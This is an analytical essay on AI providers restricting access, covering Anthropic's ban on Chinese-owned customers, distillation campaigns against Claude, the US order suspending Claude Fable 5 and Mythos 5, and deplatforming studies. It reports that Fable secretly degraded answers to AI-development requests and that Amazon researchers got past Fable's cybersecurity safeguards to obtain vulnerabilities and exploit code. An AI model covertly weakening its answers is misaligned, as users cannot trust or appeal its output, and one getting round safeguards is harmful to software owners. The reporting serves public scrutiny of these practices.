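On 4 September 2025, Anthropic banned companies controlled from places where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. According to *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places. A smaller stake could still count if it brings control. The Decoder reported that the rule also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider.

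Anthropic argued that China can legally compel its companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that their foreign subsidiaries could use Claude to build tools for the military. It added that these subsidiaries might use distillation to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. Competition was therefore one of Anthropic's stated reasons, though it described a contest between countries and did not mention its own sales.

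The rule took effect immediately and potentially covered ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025) reported that Trae, a coding tool backed by ByteDance, dropped Claude that November but kept models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Anthropic also closes accounts it suspects belong to individuals in China, and users there often complain that it gives no warning, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*.

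Some Chinese companies found ways round the ban, but others now have their own reasons to stay away. In July 2026 Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code after reports of hidden code in the tool that could flag users in China, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. An Anthropic employee said the code was an experiment, begun in March, to stop account abuse.

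The risk that China will force a company to share data seems the weaker part of Anthropic's case, because a Claude customer sends its data to Anthropic and gets back only answers. The risk that a company will use those answers in military work is more serious. That risk is much greater with a large technology group that has defence contracts than with a Chinese-owned furniture maker that uses Claude to write to customers in Germany, but the rule treats them alike. Anthropic could have banned only AI developers and companies with military ties, or let low-risk businesses apply for an exemption. It would then have had to investigate what each customer does, which the customer could lie about and which is usually harder to check than ownership.

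The rule also depends on Anthropic's list of supported regions. Anthropic justified the rule by pointing to authoritarian governments, but it affects a company controlled by such a government only if Anthropic has left that government's country off the list.

The revenue Anthropic expected to lose is evidence that its block on Chinese-owned firms was about security. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Much of that business could go to OpenAI and Google, as Trae's did. Anthropic might still profit later if Chinese labs fell behind or if US officials came to prefer it as a supplier, but a company interested mainly in sales would probably not have acted first and alone.

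### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For example, a lab that wants its model to write better code sends thousands of programming tasks to the teacher through the API and saves the answers. It then adjusts its own model's parameters until the model gives similar answers. If this works, the student also gets better at programming tasks outside that set.

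The student model learns more when the teacher model's answers include the reasoning behind them, so the lab may prompt the teacher to write out its reasoning step by step. The lab can also have the teacher score the student's attempts at a task, then train the student to produce whatever scores highly.

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they regard it as copying when a competitor distils their models. The competitor copies what the model can do without ever obtaining its parameters.

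Anthropic also regards distillation as a security problem. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. A model trained only on Claude's good answers about code does not learn which requests Claude would refuse. If its developer releases the weights publicly, nobody can take them back. Anthropic added that distillation helps Chinese labs catch up despite US export controls on advanced chips.

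The first of these arguments is true but not specific to distillation, because a lab can add or omit safeguards whether or not it distilled its model. Distillation matters for security mainly because it may give a careless developer a capable model sooner.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers and to suggest how to answer politically sensitive questions in a way that would pass Chinese censorship.

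A single such request can look ordinary. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

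In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies. They said the companies had also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

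None of the three labs accused in February had answered publicly when TechInformed covered the story. China's Commerce Ministry replied to the September advisory the next day. It called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

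The ministry's complaint of a double standard has some merit, because the American agencies mentioned xAI's Grok only as a target, even though Musk admitted that xAI had used distillation too. OpenAI was more consistent and used that admission against Musk's companies.

Independent researchers have mostly questioned the evidence. After US officials accused Moonshot of stealing American technology for its Kimi K3 model, several researchers pointed out that the officials had not shown any distillation, and some credited Moonshot's own technical advances (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Nathan Lambert, an American open-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic's claims were not transparent enough to be fully believable. He also had little sympathy for labs that wanted government action against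 companies that paid for Claude and used it normally, even if the terms of service banned them.

Anthropic's account is detailed enough that large-scale misuse seems likely, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI had made similar accusations. But Anthropic described its technical records without publishing them. It also said resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes an exact count harder to trust. Its figures also don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that neither Anthropic nor the agencies had measured how much China's AI industry owes to distillation.

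Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look large. It supports strict export controls, and it used the February findings to argue that Chinese labs' rapid progress did not prove those controls had failed.

Even so, blocking distillation is easier to justify than banning customers by owner, because it can target what someone does. Anthropic's recent models refuse requests to reproduce their hidden reasoning, whoever sends them. Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Stricter identity checks might stop more fake accounts, but they would also inconvenience honest customers. In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner described this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use (Toner, 2026).

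### Weaker help with building AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Lambert and other researchers soon found in it that Fable would answer requests for help developing leading AI models, but that Anthropic would deliberately make the answers worse. These included requests about systems for preparing training data, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

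The passage listed three methods Anthropic could use: rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations as it worked, or adding a small set of extra parameters that changed its behaviour. Users were told when Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards had been triggered, but this safeguard would "not be visible to the user", according to the system card. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the practice in that document, but a researcher would not know when an answer had been weakened.

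Anthropic estimated that its covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Lambert objected that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and called the policy market entrenchment. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Goldman also notes that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier.

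Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days. It said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). It had chosen a hidden safeguard to release Fable quickly while blocking few legitimate requests by mistake.

The revised *System Card* (2026) describes its replacement. A classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests, flags those that involve developing leading models. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Through the API, Fable refuses and returns a reason, unless the developer has arranged for another model to answer.

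Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. In autumn 2026 it still applied to a narrow set of tasks on Fable 5 and 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, and Opus 5.5 had a similar restriction. Anthropic also charges for some of these requests even when it refuses them before producing any answer. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

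### Why hidden weakening is different from a cut-off

A customer that loses access notices when its software stops working, and it can complain, appeal or buy from someone else. A customer that gets a secretly weakened answer cannot appeal because it doesn't know the answer was weakened. It may pay full price for the answer, build on it and blame its own engineers when the result fails. A university group comparing Fable with another model might also publish the wrong result.

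The visible version is more like a small cut-off. The user loses Fable for one request but keeps Opus, and can decide whether Opus is good enough. The loss is much milder than Parler's or Nayara's, though it could still matter to a start-up whose whole business is training models.

A visible restriction can still be unfair. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. But the classifiers apply to every outside developer, including those whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's. They do not stop Anthropic's own staff, who use the same underlying model in their research, according to its system card. A heading in the system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Competition may therefore have been part of the reason for them, though the heading could refer only to Anthropic's contractual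 ban on competing products.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the lab with the best model should promise not to use it to develop more advanced AI, and that everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would stay where it was while others caught up. His plan would address the accusation of self-interest, but it would work only if every lab accepted the same limit on taking the lead. A second-placed lab that refused could use the leader's model to overtake the leader and then continue developing more advanced AI.

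### The best case for each motive

Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that a company may profit from a measure and still be right about the danger. A lab usually cannot see what a customer does with a model's answers, and it cannot take them back once it discovers misuse. Anthropic's terms already banned distillation and use from China, but people still created tens of thousands of fake accounts. Broad rules that apply in advance may be the only ones that work against people willing to lie. Anthropic also gave up substantial revenue in China, which is hard to explain by greed alone.

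Anthropic's critics can answer that the company decides for itself who is dangerous, keeps most of the evidence private, and exempts its own research. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called its accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He obviously sympathizes with the accused, but American researchers with no stake in China's success said much the same about the limits on AI research.

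The critics are more persuasive about those limits, because Anthropic has already shown that it can write narrower rules. Its help pages describe programmes that give security professionals and life scientists fuller access to its models once they prove who they are, but list none for AI developers. Anthropic could create one and admit any lab whose safeguards met a published standard, including OpenAI or Google. If its concern is careless developers, it would give up only a commercial advantage by doing so.

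## What happened when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that evening. Some American organisations began regaining access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

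Anthropic had chosen to cut off Windsurf, OpenAI and Chinese-owned firms, but in June the government ordered the suspension. Anthropic complied while arguing that the order was a mistake. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, which made this the largest test so far of withdrawing an AI model already in use.

### From the release to the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. It offered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anthropic judged Mythos better at finding and exploiting such flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

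Anthropic said that its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company told the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and that officials did not object.

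Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*.

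Accounts of Jassy's part differ. The Financial Times reported that he had raised broader concerns about leading AI models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

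An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, a government official gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). In both accounts, Anthropic kept Fable online after officials wanted it down. However, Anthropic could hardly have fixed the flaw in 90 minutes, and its eventual fix took until the end of the month.

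The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### Whom the order covered

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, even if she worked for Anthropic, but not a French colleague with permanent residency. Because it covered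 all destinations, it also seems to have applied to an American using Fable in Paris.

The order named no region, and Anthropic responded by removing the models from Americans at home as well, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* and the German broadcaster DW both reported. It is therefore a mistake to describe this as a cut-off of Europeans.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality because internet addresses and payment records, which GitHub had used to infer residence, do not show citizenship. Anthropic may also know nothing about people who use its models through someone else's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign employee could be using a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent.

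Lutnick apparently understood that the order would take the models away from everyone. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the call, reported that when Amodei told him that evening that Anthropic could not keep the model available, Lutnick answered, "That's the point." *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts the exchange. If the account is accurate, the global shutdown was the purpose of the order rather than an unfortunate result of Anthropic's poor records.

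### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told Congress that the letter, unlike an ordinary licence decision, did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that they did not review it.

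Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that Fable and Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that concern. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

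The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone uses a hosted model. A customer in Toronto receives the model's answers but not its parameters. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

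One of the government's two possible replies is that access may eventually reveal part of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The other reply is that some answers are controlled technology. If Fable explained how to carry out a cyberattack, that explanation might count as information necessary for using a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought this arguable and called the legal framework plausible on its face. He wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think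 tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

The government's case looks weak for ordinary customers, who see only the model's answers. It is strongest for employees who can access the model's parameters, because those are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

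Anthropic did not sue over the order. Its customer Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on the order.

### How the shutdown spread

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page about three and a half hours after receiving the letter, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted a notice 36 minutes later, which is preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows the effect on Netlify, a smaller company, early the next morning.

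| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Government demands that Anthropic take down both models, by the Anthropic source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access on Bedrock |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost Fable |
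| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports that requests to Fable are failing |

Netlify and Vercel, which host websites, both run gateways that pass developers' requests to models from several companies. Neither company had any part in the dispute. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, "We do not know if or when access to the model will be restored." Some people found out only afterwards, including letsgetspatial, who wrote *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown* and learned of the suspension from an email on Saturday morning.

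Most users could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which had been one of Anthropic's best models until that week. Opus scored 45.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, compared with 53.3% for Fable, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The State of AI, a small news site, reported that sessions already running on Fable failed with errors, while new requests went to a weaker model.

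Switching could be harder for businesses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to search their systems for anything that still used Fable, including tools that automatically adopted the newest model. A company with such a tool might have depended on Fable without choosing it. The firm also warned that businesses might need to test a replacement model or check it against promises they had made to their customers.

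Opus 4.8 began returning more errors at about 10 p.m. that night, a little over an hour after the suspension, according to IsDown's log. A rush of former Fable users could have caused the increase, but the log also lists errors on Opus 4.8 and other Claude models earlier in the week, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

### Did the shutdown stop people's work?

Legion has given the most specific public account of lost work. In its lawsuit, it said it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", and that each day without it disrupted its product and sidelined its engineers. It called the harm "existential", according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so even an accurate nationality check would have excluded them.

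Legion needed to show serious harm to win its case. Its engineers may well have lost work they had begun on Fable, and a start-up competing with firms that have better models has reason to worry about a long ban. The claim that losing Fable threatened Legion's survival is harder to accept, because Fable had been available for only three days and the company could presumably have gone back to the older models it had used until 9 June.

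The interruption may have mattered more for Mythos, even though far fewer organisations had it. They were using it to search for vulnerabilities in their own software and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the restriction shortened the limited time security teams had to prepare before attackers could make full use of such models. AWS had offered Mythos 5 only to customers who already had Mythos Preview, an earlier version. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so these customers may have been able to return to the preview, though Anthropic's statement did not name it.

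The order also disrupted work at Anthropic. Axios reported that many of the company's foreign-born employees needed the models for their jobs. Those who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents remained barred from using them for two weeks.

This is little evidence for an event of this size. It shows that Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model worldwide in less than five hours, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen if customers lost a model they had relied on for a year. By then they would have tested their products with it and trained their staff to use it, and the older models might no longer be available.

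### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks described the flaw as grave. He said Amazon had found a way through the barrier separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and he spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government was concerned that anyone with a Fable subscription might be able to do what Anthropic had allowed only vetted partners to do.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could produce the same results, and it later tested this and published the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all identified the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

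Anthropic explained that Fable's safeguards were meant to prevent this, even if weaker models could do it, because it had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. A classifier that blocks only obviously dangerous requests will miss some disguised ones, so Anthropic added a wide safety margin. It believed Amazon had got Fable to answer requests within that margin but had not unlocked its dangerous abilities.

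Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, supported Anthropic. After reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her, she said the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending software routinely need. The code they used contained flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

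The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because it covered easy vulnerabilities and Fable might have helped with difficult ones too. The blogger thezvi, who thought there had been no real bypass, suggested a better test. Researchers could check whether someone using Amazon's method could get Fable to find a flaw that Mythos had found in real, unpatched software and that weaker models had missed. Anthropic said the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison did not include such a test.

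Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model against every bypass. The classifier also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic said the centre's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, because Kessler named the centre when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk. He did not say what it had advised before the order.

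### The terms of the return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use Mythos again, but the restrictions on Fable remained.

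The new arrangement was much easier to follow than the original order because Anthropic only had to check whether an organisation was on the list, rather than check the nationality of each person who worked there. The same approach would not have worked for Fable, which anyone could buy.

Four days later, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick kept the power to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

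As its part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of its safeguards, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

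Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score how serious a bypass is. The draft considers how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If officials had accepted Anthropic's comparison, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given both sides something more precise to argue about than whether the safeguards had failed, although it would not have settled their dispute over the facts.

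Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, about 19 days after it disappeared. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock the same day, and GitHub announced its return to Copilot that evening, according to a copy of the post on TraeAI (2026). Mythos 5 returned more selectively, and Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other partners should have it even after the licence requirement ended.

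### Precaution or political pressure?

Some evidence suggests political pressure. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That could justify treating Mythos differently, but it does not explain the ban on Fable if GPT-5.5 could already do everything Amazon had got Fable to do.

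Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised Anthropic's limits on AI research, wrote that he could not tell whether the order used the law to attack Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security (quoted by thezvi in *American Government Takes Down Claude*).

Officials already had security concerns before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut it off when asked, but the episode damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, Herrera and Nolan wrote, citing The Washington Post. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company,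 according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

That history may explain why the order included Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way around safeguards on Fable, but Anthropic had already removed many of those safeguards for Mythos's vetted users, so the discovery hardly changed what those users could do. Including Mythos makes more sense if officials were worried about who the users were.

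The government was also cautious with Anthropic's main competitor. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. This makes it less likely that the administration acted only out of hostility to Anthropic. But the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after people had started using its product.

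A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had paused access itself. Even thezvi, who considered Amazon's finding trivial, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and argued its case afterwards, because refusing was likely to make matters worse.

Other critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay by a supporter of AI oversight, called the shutdown reckless and noted that the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models only ten days earlier. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for the government to have that power, with decisions based on independent assessments and protected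 against political favouritism.

The first few days of the suspension are easier to defend than the rest. Officials had a report that a widely available model might give people dangerous hacking abilities, and they could lift a suspension later but not undo a serious attack. But Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June to explain the findings, and the government still kept Fable offline for another 16 days without publishing any evidence that Amazon's method could do more than weaker models already did.

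## Does cutting a customer off stop the harm?

The US government took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 for fear that people would use it for hacking, but would-be attackers could still turn to other models. A cut-off reduces harm only if the provider picks the right customer, the customer actually loses access, and the harmful activity falls. Displacement, in which the activity moves to another provider, is hard to measure because a provider rarely sees what its former customers do elsewhere.

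### Where Parler's users went

The best evidence on displacement comes from AWS's suspension of Parler on 11 January 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) tracked people from one site to another using two panels from Nielsen, which pays people to install software that records the websites and apps they visit. The panels covered 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States between August 2020 and June 2021. The study examined Parler and ten other "fringe" sites with looser moderation than Facebook or YouTube, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan.

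More of the panel visited fringe sites while Parler was offline than before. But the Capitol riot had drawn attention to all these sites, so the newcomers might never have used Parler. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had spent that long on other fringe sites but not on Parler. They matched the groups on social background and on how active they had been. Then they calculated how each group's chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the shutdown, which lasted until 25 February:

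effect of the shutdown = change among Parler users − change in the comparison group

This method, known as difference-in-differences, gives the right answer if both groups would have changed by the same amount had Parler stayed online.

| Effect on the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 points (−21.7 to −13.5) |
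| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points (5.8 to 15.9) | +15.9 points (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | Small, not statistically significant | Small, not statistically significant |

The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets. The rows do not add up exactly because one person can visit several sites in a day. Parler's users increased their use of other fringe sites by about as much as they reduced their use of Parler, so the shutdown did not measurably reduce their overall use of fringe sites.

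The comparison looks sound. The two groups' activity had moved in parallel during December, and the shutdown had no significant effect on visits to mainstream sites such as YouTube, as one would expect if it only moved people between fringe sites. But if the riot stirred up Parler's users more than the comparison group, they might have visited more fringe sites even without the shutdown, and the study would overstate displacement. The groups are also so small that a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest fall in activity.

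More importantly, the panels recorded which sites people visited, not what they read or wrote there. AWS had worried about calls for violence, but someone who had used Parler to discuss an attack and then watched videos on Rumble would count as a displaced user, even though the threat might have gone. The study therefore shows that Parler's audience moved, but not whether the violent planning moved with it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that their results concern the loss of an entire site during exceptional political unrest, and that bans on single people or groups may work differently.

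Parler later tightened its moderation and seems to have improved. Every measure of toxic language in its posts fell significantly, according to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023). Users also shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, but more links to questionable sources overall. Some users had left for Rumble, Gab or Telegram, and the study did not measure what they wrote there.

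### Bans on people and groups

Research on smaller bans is more encouraging. After Reddit banned GreatAwakening, a community that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, and another called FatPeopleHate, many members moved to a similar site called Voat. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* compared members' activity in the six months before and after each ban. Those who moved generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, perhaps because a new community had less going on. The comparison covers only those two sites, so it would miss anything the same people posted elsewhere.

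Banning people from one site can also make them more committed to another. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied users of Gettr, a fringe alternative to Twitter. Users Twitter had banned were more active on Gettr, and more likely to stay, than matched users who could still use both sites. The study covered only verified users, who tend to be prominent, so ordinary users may behave differently.

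Yet *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title. The two findings are compatible, because a banned celebrity can post more on Gettr while getting attention from far fewer people. An influencer banned from Twitter loses many followers who won't look for another site, whereas Parler's users had already chosen a fringe site and only needed to find another one.

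### Microsoft and the Israeli military's phone recordings

AWS could read Parler's posts because they were public, but Microsoft knew much less about what a unit of the Israeli military was doing on Azure. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, announced a review on 15 August.

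Microsoft's investigators searched the company's own financial records, documents and messages rather than the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Its president, Smith, told staff on 25 September that they had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A cloud provider that does not look at customers' data will often need outsiders to tell it about abuse, and will struggle to check what they say.

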